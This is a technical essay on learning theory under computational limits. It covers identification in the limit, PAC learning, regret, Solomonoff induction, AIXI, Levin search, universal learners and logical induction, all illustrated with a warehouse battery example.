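# Learnability in theory and under a computing budget: bounded rationality for learning and reasoning agents

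## What does it mean to say that an agent will learn?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies when a procedure can improve its predictions or decisions through experience, how fast, and using what resources. Its results depend on criteria, which state exactly what a procedure must achieve to count as learning. An idealised criterion sets a standard for the limit of infinite time or data, or for a reasoner with unlimited computation. A practical criterion limits the data and computation an algorithm may use to reach a given level of performance. Saying that an agent will learn means little without specifying the criterion, because a procedure can satisfy an idealised criterion and still be useless on any real machine.

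A warehouse that stores a single make of battery can illustrate the main terms. A program reads each battery's age in whole months and predicts whether it is flat. A technician then tests the battery and reports the result. The program is the learner, and the warehouse, including its batteries and technician, is the environment. The hypothesis class is the set of predictors, programs or policies that a learner considers or is compared with. Here it contains the rule "flat from month t onward" for each t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the rule "never flat". The loss is the penalty for a prediction, 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sample is the list of tested batteries, with their ages and results. An agent is a learner that also acts. If the program chose which batteries to scrap untested, it would be an agent, and its choices would limit what it could find out, since a scrapped battery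 yields no test result.

Regret is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best member of a comparison class over the same rounds. Suppose batteries vary, so no rule is perfect. If the program makes 90 mistakes on 1,000 batteries, and the best single rule, chosen with hindsight, would have made 70, the regret is 20, or 0.02 per battery.

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describes learning as selection from a set of candidate rules, and compares the learner to someone who picks an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate shoot once. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good archer, but also a poor one who hits the bullseye by luck. A rich hypothesis class therefore needs more data, and searching it usually takes more computation.

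Any claim of learnability has to settle four questions:

- Compared with what? The standard may be the exact truth, or only the best rule in the class.
- In which environments? The batteries may arrive at random from one steady supply, or in an order that an opponent picks to cause mistakes.
- How soon? The claim may name a number of batteries, or only say "eventually".
- With how much computation? The learner may have a fixed budget of steps per battery, or as many as it likes.

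### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold gave one of the earliest precise answers in a 1967 article about learning languages, where a language is a set of strings. In his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner receives one unit of information at each step and guesses which language from a known class is the right one. The class is learnable if there is an algorithm that, for any language in the class, makes the same correct guess at every step after some finite time.

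The battery problem passes this test. Assume that flatness depends only on age and that a battery of every age eventually turns up. The learner guesses "never flat" until it meets a flat battery, and from then on guesses the lowest age at which it has seen one. If batteries go flat at month t, the guess is right for good once a battery aged t appears. If they never go flat, the guess was right from the start, but the learner can never be sure that it has finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* makes the same point with an ornithologist who conjectures that all ravens are black, and uses William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the truth.

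Some things cannot be learned even with unlimited time. Gold distinguished an informant, which labels each string as in or out of the language, from a text, which lists only the strings in the language. He found that the broad class of context-sensitive languages is learnable from an informant, but that even the much simpler class of regular languages is not learnable from a text.

Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, explains why no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and one infinite language L. Suppose a learner could. Then some finite list of strings from L must make it guess L and keep that guess whatever further strings of L follow. (Otherwise, a teacher could present all the strings of L in a way that kept changing the learner's guess forever.) Now suppose the teacher presents that list and then repeats its first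 string forever. This is a fair presentation of the finite language that contains only the strings on the list. But all of those strings also belong to L, so the learner keeps guessing L and is wrong.

In Shafer's formal version, the learner must be a program that halts on every finite input, but it can run for any length of time. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows how permissive this requirement is. Gold had proved that no algorithm can learn, from inputs and outputs alone, the whole class of functions that some program computes on every input. The paper proves, however, that the functions computable in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) are learnable in the limit. One such learner lists all programs, each with a limit on its steps so that every check ends, and always guesses the first one that fits the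 data. It still counts as learning even if it must reject an astronomical number of wrong programs before it reaches the right one.

### PAC learning

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) allows the learner's rule to be inexact but limits the number of examples the learner can use to find it. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner must use a stated number of examples to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is at most ε. The examples are drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution, and the error is measured on that same distribution. The stated number may depend on ε, δ and the hypothesis class, but it must work for every distribution.

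Suppose the learner uses the same battery rule, but batteries now arrive at random. The rule errs only on ages between the true month t and the lowest flat age seen so far. That gap can hold more than 5% of all batteries only if every battery in the sample fell outside a range of ages, starting at t, that contains more than 5% of the supply. The chance of this after n batteries is below 0.95ⁿ, which is just under 1% at n = 90. So 90 batteries suffice for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, whether batteries die at month 3 or month 300. Gold's criterion sets no limit on how many batteries the same learner may need on the same class. Most of the difference comes from letting the learner be slightly wrong about cases it will rarely meet.

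For general classes, the number of examples needed depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The battery rules have VC dimension 1, because no rule calls an older battery good and a younger one flat. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) restates the known result that, when the class contains rules with arbitrarily small error, the best achievable worst-case error after n examples is on the order of d/n for VC dimension d. If the VC dimension is infinite, the worst-case error never approaches zero.

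Nothing in the last two paragraphs limits computation, but Valiant's own definition required the learner to run in time polynomial in the desired accuracy and confidence (he used one parameter for both), the size of the target program and the number of variables. In later usage, "PAC learning" on its own often means only that enough examples exist, while "efficient" PAC learning must also run in polynomial time.

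### Vanishing average regret

Unlike the two criteria so far, regret does not require assuming that some rule is right or that the data come from a fixed source. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) describes the usual set-up, a game between a player and an adversary. In each round, the player assigns weights to n "experts" (here, rules), the adversary assigns each expert a loss between 0 and 1, and the player's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. The player succeeds if its regret divided by the number of rounds T goes to zero, even against the worst adversary. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) traces this property, called Hannan consistency, to a 1957 paper.

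A standard method keeps a weight for every rule and shrinks it exponentially with that rule's losses. At a suitable rate, regret is at most √((T/2) ln N) for N rules, a bound that *Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013) restates. If the warehouse discards every battery after 15 months, only 16 rules make different predictions. Over 1,000 batteries the bound is about 37, or 0.037 per battery; over 100,000 it is about 0.004 per battery. A learner with low regret can still make many mistakes if all 16 rules are poor.

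Adding rules can increase the computation needed far more than the data needed. With 2¹⁰⁰ rules instead of 16, the bound on regret over 1,000 rounds rises only from 37 to about 186, but a program that keeps a separate weight for each rule would have to update about 10³⁰ numbers per battery.

The cut to a finite class was necessary for vanishing regret against every adversary. If the class again includes the battery rules for every month, an adversary can start with 2ᵀ possible values of t. Each round, it presents a battery from the middle of the remaining range and declares whichever result the learner thought less likely. The learner loses at least half a point, and half of the range remains. After T rounds, the learner has lost at least T/2 points, while one rule has made no mistakes. So although the full class is identifiable in the limit and PAC learnable from 90 examples, no learner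 can guarantee vanishing regret on it against every adversary.

| Criterion | Compared with what | Environments | How soon | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification in the limit | The exact target | Every target in the class, every complete presentation | Some finite time, with no bound | Any program that halts |
| PAC learning | A target in the class, up to error ε | Every distribution, independent examples | A sample size known in advance | No limit |
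| Efficient PAC learning | As for PAC | As for PAC | A polynomial number of examples | Polynomial time |
| Vanishing average regret | The best rule in hindsight | Every sequence of losses | In the limit; many methods also have explicit bounds | No limit |

### The order of the quantifiers

"For every environment there is a time after which the learner does well" allows a different time for each environment. "There is a time after which the learner does well in every environment" is a stronger claim, because it requires one time that works for all of them. A learner that satisfies the stronger claim also satisfies the weaker one, but the converse does not hold.

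Suppose the batteries arrive in order of age, one for each month. If they die at month t, the learner's guess is correct from observation t onward, so every environment has a time from which the guess stays correct. No single time works for all environments, whatever algorithm the learner uses. After N good batteries, the data are identical whether the batteries die at month N + 1, at month N + 2 or never, and one guess can be right in at most one of these cases. A guarantee in the limit is of the weaker kind, which ensures that performance eventually becomes good but sets no time by which it must.

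The statistical criteria differ in the same way. Bousquet and colleagues call a class universally learnable at rate R if there is a learner such that, for every distribution under which the class contains near-perfect rules, its expected error after n examples is at most C·R(cn) for some constants C and c. These constants can depend on the distribution, whereas PAC learning requires the same constants for every distribution. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) calls this the crucial difference.

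Their simplest case, a finite class of rules, shows that an exponential rate does not determine how many examples a learner needs. Let ε be the smallest error above zero of any rule in the class. The chance that some imperfect rule fits all n examples is at most the number of rules times (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the error falls exponentially. With 16 battery rules and ε = 0.1, the bound drops below 1 after 27 batteries. In a warehouse where the nearest wrong rule errs on only one battery in 10,000, the bound stays above 1, and so gives no information, until about 27,700 batteries. The rate is exponential in both warehouses, and the learner does not know which one it is in.

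The extreme case is the class of all measurable functions, roughly every rule that probability theory can handle. Bousquet and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, some algorithm drives the expected error to zero for every distribution whose labels follow such a rule. But for any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which that algorithm does no better than that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

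There is still a fair argument for the weaker order. Bousquet and colleagues object that the PAC standard lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, whereas in practice the source of data stays the same as the learner collects more. Some classes that are not PAC learnable can still be learned at an exponential rate for every distribution. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to data that no rule in the class fits well. With uniform constants, the excess error either shrinks like 1/√n or does not shrink to zero. With constants that depend on the distribution, there are four possible rates, from exponential to arbitrarily slow. I think these results describe real learning curves better than a worst-case bound can, but someone who does not yet know the distribution cannot use them to find a sample size.

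### Reasoners with and without limits

The fourth question, about computation, is the easiest to leave out because the standard theory of rational belief leaves it out too. That theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Ordinary probability theory builds this in by giving every provable statement probability 1, so nobody who obeys the theory can be unsure about a distant digit of π. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who pointed out the absurd result that a person who has to bet on such a digit must compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would run into paradox, but he could not prove it.

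Even checking beliefs for consistency can take an impractical amount of computation. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered someone with 140 logically independent beliefs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports his figure of about 1.4 tredecillion (a 43-digit number) items to check. The article mistakenly calls these items pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false, all of which a full truth table would have to cover. The article estimates that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. Defenders of ideal standards reply that physics also starts with frictionless models. The article responds that physicists add friction later, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final.

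The economist Herbert Simon wanted theories of rationality to include the agent's limits from the start. In 1955 he proposed to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms have in the environments where they live. He later named this bounded rationality. The term now covers many theories, some about how people decide and some about how they should. One precise theory that developed from it is bounded optimality, which ranks the programs that a given machine can run.

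Three further notions measure how much structure data contain and how much of it a limited learner can use. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute this length for every string.

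Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity counts only programs that finish within a given time limit. For example, a short program can list which of the first million programs halt within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps by running them all, but no physical machine will finish running it. Under a realistic time limit, the list may have no description much shorter than itself.

A sequence is pseudorandom if it is fully determined, yet no method within a given computing bound can predict it better than chance. Cryptographers believe that fast generators can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into millions of pseudorandom bits. Such a sequence has low complexity even with a time bound, because the seed and the generator describe it. Given enough of the sequence, a learner with unlimited computation could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and predict the rest, but a learner with a feasible budget can't do better than chance. This is why Valiant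 could argue as early as 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but not learnable.

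## How can a learner be optimal in the limit and useless in practice?

### Solomonoff induction

A learner with unlimited computation could break a pseudorandom generator by trying every seed. Around 1960 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, went further and described a predictor that tries every program. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence from all the programs that could have produced the bits so far. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. (The programming language must not allow one program to be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.) Each new bit eliminates the programs that output a different one. The predicted probability of a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*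 (2011) presents this as standard Bayesian reasoning over a hypothesis class that contains every computable environment.

The method's guarantee has a short proof. Suppose a program of k bits generates the sequence. It starts with weight 2^−k and is never eliminated, so the total weight never falls below 2^−k. A predictor that always predicts the bit with more weight behind it loses at least half of the remaining weight with each mistake, so it makes at most k mistakes, however long the sequence is. If the predictor gives probabilities instead, its error on each bit is 1 − p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct value. Each bit multiplies the remaining weight by at most p, so the product of the p's is at least 2^−k. Since 1 − p never exceeds ln(1/p), the errors add up to at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k.

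Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state this bound with an added constant to account for the choice of programming language. They also give a version for random sequences. If a k-bit program computes the true probabilities, the expected sum of squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities is at most (k/2) ln 2 plus a constant.

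These bounds do not include running time. Suppose a cryptographic generator and its secret seed together take 5,000 bits to write down. Over a million output bits, a feasible learner that can only guess has a total error of about 500,000, while Solomonoff's predictor has a total error of at most about 3,500, plus the constant.

The bounds also don't limit how late the errors can occur. In the battery example, the batteries arrive in order of age, one for each month, and go flat at month t. If t is about a million, a program for the sequence needs roughly 30 bits to specify t, plus a fixed overhead, so the total error is at most about 21 plus a constant. Most of that error can fall at month t, after almost a million correct predictions. Someone who doesn't know the environment also doesn't know the program length k.

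Often only some of the bits need to be predicted. In the warehouse, descriptions of batteries alternate with test results, and the program has to predict only the results. The original bound is weak here because k covers the whole sequence, including the descriptions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of sorting films into colour and black-and-white, where the rule is simple but any realistic model of the films is complex. They prove that the sum of squared errors on the labels alone is at most polynomial in the length of the labelling program, provided that the program runs within a fixed time limit. The plain sum of errors can still grow without bound. For N unfavourably chosen inputs, it can reach the order of log N/(log log N)², even if the correct label is always 0. This growth is very slow, but it means that this predictor cannot guarantee a finite total error on the labels, even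 with unlimited computation.

### Why no program can match it

Calculating the exact weight of the programs that fit some data requires knowing which programs will eventually output those data and which will run forever without doing so. This is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm solves. A computer can approximate the weight by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that fits. The estimates converge on the right prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such quantities limit computable, meaning that an "anytime algorithm" exists for them, which always has a current answer and improves it as it runs. But nothing indicates when the current answer is close. The predictor therefore needs enough data and enough computation, with no known point at which either is enough.

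*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* describes incomputability as the critical flaw of Solomonoff induction, an otherwise elegant theory, and asks whether some computable predictor could be universal instead. No computable predictor can be universal for the class of all computable sequences. For any such predictor, there is a program that runs it on the bits so far and then outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor's error on this sequence is at least one half on every bit. Yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so Solomonoff induction would have a finite total error on the same sequence.

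This is the adversary from the regret game, written as a program. The argument also holds under a time limit, because the program needs hardly more time per bit than the predictor it defeats. A predictor with a given time budget must therefore fail on some sequence that takes only slightly more time to generate, so a universal method that can actually run has to take more time than the programs it competes with. The methods below differ mainly in where they spend that extra time.

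### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It weighs programs as possible environments, again favouring short ones, and always takes the action with the highest expected value (*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, 2018). Its actions determine its data, so whether it explores enough to learn is a separate problem. AIXI is even further from computable than Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter proved that by default it is not limit computable, so no anytime algorithm converges on its choices (*On the Computability of AIXI*, 2015). A version that comes within ε of the best expected reward is limit computable.

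AIXItl, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is a computable variant of AIXI that competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs it can thereby prove never overestimate their reward. At every decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as every program it keeps, but a program that acts well and cannot justify a high estimate may lose to a worse one.

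Each decision takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. With l = 100, which allows programs of less than 13 bytes, each decision requires about 10³⁰ program runs. At a billion billion runs per second, one decision would take about 40,000 years. The search through proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. For proofs of length P, the search takes on the order of P² · 2^P steps before the first action.

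### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^−ℓ of the computing time. It checks each output and stops at the first correct one. If some ℓ-bit program solves the problem in s steps, including the check, the search finds a correct answer within 2^ℓ · s steps, even if the user doesn't know which program that is.

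The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so the search is optimal up to a constant factor for every problem of this type. But a 250-byte solver is 2,000 bits long, which makes the constant about 10⁶⁰², and each extra byte multiplies it by 256.

The algorithm in Hutter's (2002) *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* moves most of the overhead into an additive constant. It searches for proofs that a program solves the given problem within a stated time, and spends most of its effort running the program with the best proven time so far. Its running time is at most five times that of the fastest such program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to evaluate the time bound, plus another constant. That last constant includes a factor of 2^(L+1) for a proof of L bits, which exceeds 10³⁰¹ for a proof of 1,000 bits. Hutter warns that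 the usual notation, which drops constants, can be severely misleading because it treats 10⁴² as equivalent to 1. *The New AI* describes additive constants as generally preferable to multiplicative ones, but notes that either type may make universal search infeasible.

Levin disagrees that the constants must be enormous. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022), he argues that because human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove deep theorems, they must contain some fairly efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. A universal search needs a programming language so economical that good ideas have very short programs. Levin suspects that people's broad agreement about what is "neat" reflects something like such a language, though he calls this just a feeling. He also poses a formal version as an open question, which asks whether a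 problem such as colouring graphs with three colours has an algorithm that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten on any infinite set of graphs. A positive answer would show that a small constant is possible for such problems, but it would not make the constants small in the languages that programmers use now.

He also recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov, whose work had inspired the search, found its optimality too abstract for the problem at hand. Kolmogorov was more interested in Levin's remark that all search problems reduce to a single one, which became part of the theory of NP-completeness. Levin hurried to publish both results together because he was in trouble with the Soviet authorities and feared losing access to journals.

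### The Turing-universal learner

Levin's search needs a way to check answers, and a learner has no such check for a prediction rule. It can, however, estimate how often a rule is wrong by trying it on fresh data. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, used this to build a learner that eventually matches the best learning algorithm for any source of data. Given a time limit T(n) and n independent samples, it works as follows:

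1. List the first log n programs in a fixed order of all programs (the logarithm is natural).
2. Run each of them as a learning algorithm on the first 99% of the samples, and stop it after T(n) steps.
3. Test each resulting predictor on the last 1% of the samples.
4. Output the predictor with the fewest errors in the test.

Let G(n) be the expected error, after n samples, of some rival algorithm that respects the time limit, and G*(n) that of the universal learner. Then, for large enough n,

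G*(n) ≤ G(0.99n) + 15√(log log n / n).

The first term on the right appears because the rival, as one of the programs on the list, trains on only 99% of the data. The second is the price of choosing by a test that may mislead. If K predictors each have an estimated error from 0.01n samples, the largest gap between an estimate and the truth is, on average, at most 5√(2 log 2K)/√n. The learner can lose by this gap twice, once because the best predictor looked worse than it is and once because the chosen one looked better. Setting K = log n gives nearly the term above. (The proof yields a slightly larger expression, which drops below the simplified one only when n passes e²⁵⁶, or about 10¹¹¹. At a million samples the difference is between 0.026 and 0.024.)

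If the rival's error falls like n^−α with α below one half, the universal learner's error falls with the same exponent and almost the same constant. The running time is close to optimal too. The learner runs log n programs instead of one, each for T(n) steps, so Nakkiran gives the total as T(n) times a power of log n. This holds if scoring a predictor on the held-out samples takes at most about as long as training it. A predictor that needed T(n) steps per sample would raise the total by a factor of order n. Another version, which needs no time limit, runs the programs side by side, keeps the best predictor found so far and can stop at any moment.

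The guarantee holds only "for large enough n". It covers the k-th program only after the learner has reached that program, which takes more than e^k samples. There is therefore still reason to search for better learning algorithms, even though the guarantee may appear to end that search.

| Samples | Programs tried | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 14 | 0.024 |
| 1 billion | 21 | 0.0008 |
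| 3 × 10⁴³ | 100 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10⁸⁰ | 184 | below 10⁻³⁸ |

With a million samples, the added error is small enough for many purposes, but the learner has tried only about 14 programs. If it tries all binary strings in order of length, the first 14 are the strings of one to three bits, and no practical language has a useful learning algorithm that short. The learner needs about e¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁴³, samples to reach the 100th program. With roughly 10⁸⁰ samples, one for every atom in the observable universe, it would reach program 184, which has only seven bits. The first ten-bit program comes at position 1,023 and needs more than 10⁴⁴⁴ samples, whereas 90 samples were enough for the simple battery rule.

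Nakkiran points out that the learner will eventually match a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the samples, since some program contains the model's exact weights. If each of its 175 billion weights takes 16 bits, that program is nearly three trillion bits long. A program of b bits can sit at a position near 2^b, so the learner could need about e^(2^b) samples to match the model.

Testing more programs would add little statistical error. With a million samples, the formula for K predictors gives an added error of 0.054 for a million programs, enough to cover nearly all strings of up to 19 bits. But the learner would then take a million times T(n) steps instead of 14 times T(n). With 2¹⁰⁰ programs, the added error would still be only about 0.12, but the running time would be far too long to be practical. The short list keeps the learner fast, but it also leaves out good algorithms at any sample size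 anyone will ever have. Held-out data can pick well among a huge number of candidates, but only if there is enough computing time to train them all.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner is best everywhere. Most of them concern a fixed number of samples, so they don't rule out a learner that matches every rival on every distribution in the limit. Suppose a warehouse has 2,000 batteries with different serial numbers, each equally likely to be drawn, and any pattern of good and flat batteries is possible. After 1,000 labelled samples, the learner must predict from the serial number alone whether a battery is good. At least 1,000 serial numbers remain unseen. Averaged over all patterns, any guess about an unseen battery is right half the time, so the average error is at least 25%. Therefore, on some pattern this learner errs at least 25% of the time, while a predictor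 that already contains the correct table for that pattern makes no errors.

This theorem applies to the universal learner too. Nakkiran gives two reasons why it does not contradict the learner's guarantee. One is the order of the quantifiers. The theorem fixes the sample size and then picks a bad distribution for it, whereas the guarantee fixes the distribution and then lets the sample grow. In a warehouse of 2,000 batteries, a program that memorises results eventually sees every serial number. To make the program fail at a larger sample size, an opponent must switch to a larger warehouse.

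The other reason is that the universal learner competes only with computable rivals. The theorem compares a learner with whatever predictor suits the chosen distribution. The universal learner is compared only with learning algorithms that have a finite description and respect the time limit, and each of those has a finite place in the list. This restriction excludes little of practical value, since nobody could use an algorithm without a finite description. The guarantee is so weak because the order of the quantifiers has changed, which leaves no limit on how many samples the learner may need.

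### Measuring progress when optimal rates are easy

Nakkiran calls the learner a theoretical curiosity and asks how else researchers should measure progress in learning algorithms if the best possible asymptotic rate is so easy to get.

Changing the list of programs can make the learner much better or worse in practice without changing its guarantee in the limit. If 1,000 programs that always answer "flat" are added to the front, the program at position k moves to position k + 1,000, and the number of samples needed to reach it grows by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴. If a well-designed learning algorithm is put at the front instead, the learner performs nearly as well as that algorithm with a million samples, apart from the loss of 1% of the training data and the small added error. Only this last learner is useful, but asymptotic rates cannot rank it above the other two.

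On this view, much of the progress in machine learning consists of moving good programs towards the front of the search order. Levin's search also depends on how programs are ranked, since a program's length in the chosen language determines its share of the time. *The New AI* generalises this share to a probability that represents the searcher's initial bias, and the slowdown is one divided by the probability of the program that works. Experience with earlier problems can change that bias, whose effect an argument about the limit treats as only a constant factor.

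So a measure of progress has to give the error an algorithm reaches with a specified sample size and computing budget. Levin suggests a similar measure of difficulty for search. It adds the length of a program that finds the solution to the logarithm of the program's running time, and takes the smallest such sum. It applies to a single task, such as finding a proof of Fermat's theorem, whereas the usual theory describes only how difficulty grows across a family of tasks.

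Rates are still worth knowing. If an algorithm's error already follows a power law at the sample sizes people use, the exponent helps predict how far the error will fall with more data. The universal learner also shows that a single algorithm can have the best rate everywhere, contrary to common belief. But it shows too that we can't infer that an algorithm is good from its rate without knowing the sample size at which that rate sets in.

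### What running time adds to the data

The universal learner stops every program at a time limit, because otherwise it could wait forever for one that never finishes. Papazov and Flammarion show that the same difficulty determines what a learner can identify in the limit. They consider the general recursive functions, which are all the functions that some program computes, including those for which the program never halts on some inputs. Gold proved that inputs and outputs are not enough to identify the functions defined on every input, and his theorem also applies to this larger class. A candidate program that has not yet produced an answer may be slow or may never produce one, so the learner can never safely reject it.

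Rough information about running time removes this obstacle. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can identify every general recursive function in the limit if each input and output comes with a bound, up to an unknown constant factor, on the number of steps the computation took. A robot could get such a bound by typing an input into a terminal and timing the reply with its own clock. The result holds without further assumptions if the observed machine is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For other physical machines, it assumes that a Turing machine can simulate them with a known kind of slowdown.

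The learner again guesses the first program that fits the data, but it now bases its step limits on the reported times. It starts with C = 1 and runs the first C programs on every input seen so far, allowing each run C times the reported number of steps. Whenever none of these programs gives all the right outputs in time, it raises C by one. Once C is at least as large as both the position of a correct program and the unknown constant, that program passes every test. The computation required still grows faster than exponentially with the size of the program.

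Requiring each update to run in polynomial time does little to rule out such learners if they are allowed any number of updates. Papazov and Flammarion describe a "cheap trick" that meets the requirement. The learner stops checking programs after a polynomial number of steps and outputs the first one it has not yet rejected. As data accumulate, it has time for more checks and still ends up with the right program, but until then its guesses may contradict data it has already seen.

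No algorithm can calculate, from a description of a Turing machine, how much data a learner needs to identify what the machine computes, even if the learner watches it read, write and move at every step, with only its internal state hidden. For any program and input, we can build two machines that, given a string of m characters, run the program on that input for m steps. If the program halts within that time, one machine outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Otherwise, the two behave identically. No learner can tell them apart until it sees a string long enough for the program to halt. If an algorithm could calculate how much data the learner needs, we could test both machines on all strings up to that length and find out whether the program ever halts, which Turing proved impossible in general.

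Both machines run in linear time, so restricting the class to very fast functions does not help. Papazov and Flammarion suggest that counting examples may be fairer than adding up their lengths, since a single very long string could separate the two machines. They leave open whether a polynomial-time learner could always succeed with a polynomial number of examples.

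## Can a reasoner with limited computation hold beliefs that no efficient critic can exploit?

### Uncertainty about facts that already follow

The learners described so far are uncertain about data they have not yet seen. A reasoner can also be uncertain about something that already follows from what it knows. Suppose a computer has an input wire and an output wire, and we know exactly which program it runs. If a coin toss sets the input, we cannot predict the output without seeing the coin, however hard we think. If the program instead calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, we are uncertain only because we have not done the calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to introduce logical uncertainty, which thinking alone can reduce.

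Savage's example of a bet on a digit of π shows that the axioms of probability do not allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact that one has yet to calculate. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A implies B, the axioms make B at least as probable as A. If φ is true, arithmetic proves it, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The probability of φ must be at least that of 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must have probability 0. Most people would give φ a probability of 10% before calculating the digit, which violates the axioms in both cases.

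One repair is to apply the rule only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This does not settle which probabilities to use before then. A reasoner could give every statement probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards. It would be right about every theorem in the limit, but its probabilities would add nothing to a list of proofs. A useful reasoner has to assign informative probabilities before it has a proof, as mathematicians do when they become more confident in an unproved conjecture.

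### Prices and traders

The classic defence of the probability axioms uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. If someone's probabilities break the axioms, there is a Dutch book whose bets they would all regard as fair. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the other person doesn't can also build a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the bookmakers' computing power.

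Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.40 expresses a probability of 40%. The reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at its own prices. A "deductive process" adds proved sentences to a list each day. In the main example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

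A trader is a program that, on day n, produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at that day's prices. It is efficiently computable if it produces the rule in a number of steps polynomial in n.

A trader's holdings have to be valued before anyone knows which sentences are true, so they are given a value in each plausible world. The plausible worlds on a given day are all the ways of marking sentences true or false that agree with the list so far and with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the prices if the values of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, have a floor but no ceiling, which means it risks a limited amount and can gain an unlimited amount. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

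A trader can profit even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5 dollars. Once the list contains "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. The criterion therefore counts profits from inconsistent prices as well as from false ones.

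### A trader who buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60

Suppose the price of φ keeps falling to 0.40 and rising to 0.60 forever. A trader with no money buys one share on credit at 0.40, sells it at 0.60 and repeats.

| Price | Trade | Cash | Net worth if φ is false | Net worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Buys 1 share | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | Sells it | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | Buys 1 share | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
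| 0.60 | Sells it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | Buys 1 share | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | Sells it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The trader never risks more than 40 cents. After 500 swings it has 100 dollars, and it doesn't need to estimate whether φ is true. Since the price swings forever, the trader's gains are unbounded, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor. The same argument works for any two thresholds, and therefore every price of a logical inductor must converge.

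The criterion only admits trading rules that change continuously with the prices, so the actual proof needs a trader that meets this condition, such as one that buys and sells fractions of a share. This trader starts buying when the price falls below 0.45 and, at 0.40 or less, buys enough to bring its holding to one full share. It starts selling above 0.55 and sells everything at 0.60 or more. Each full swing therefore earns at least 0.10.

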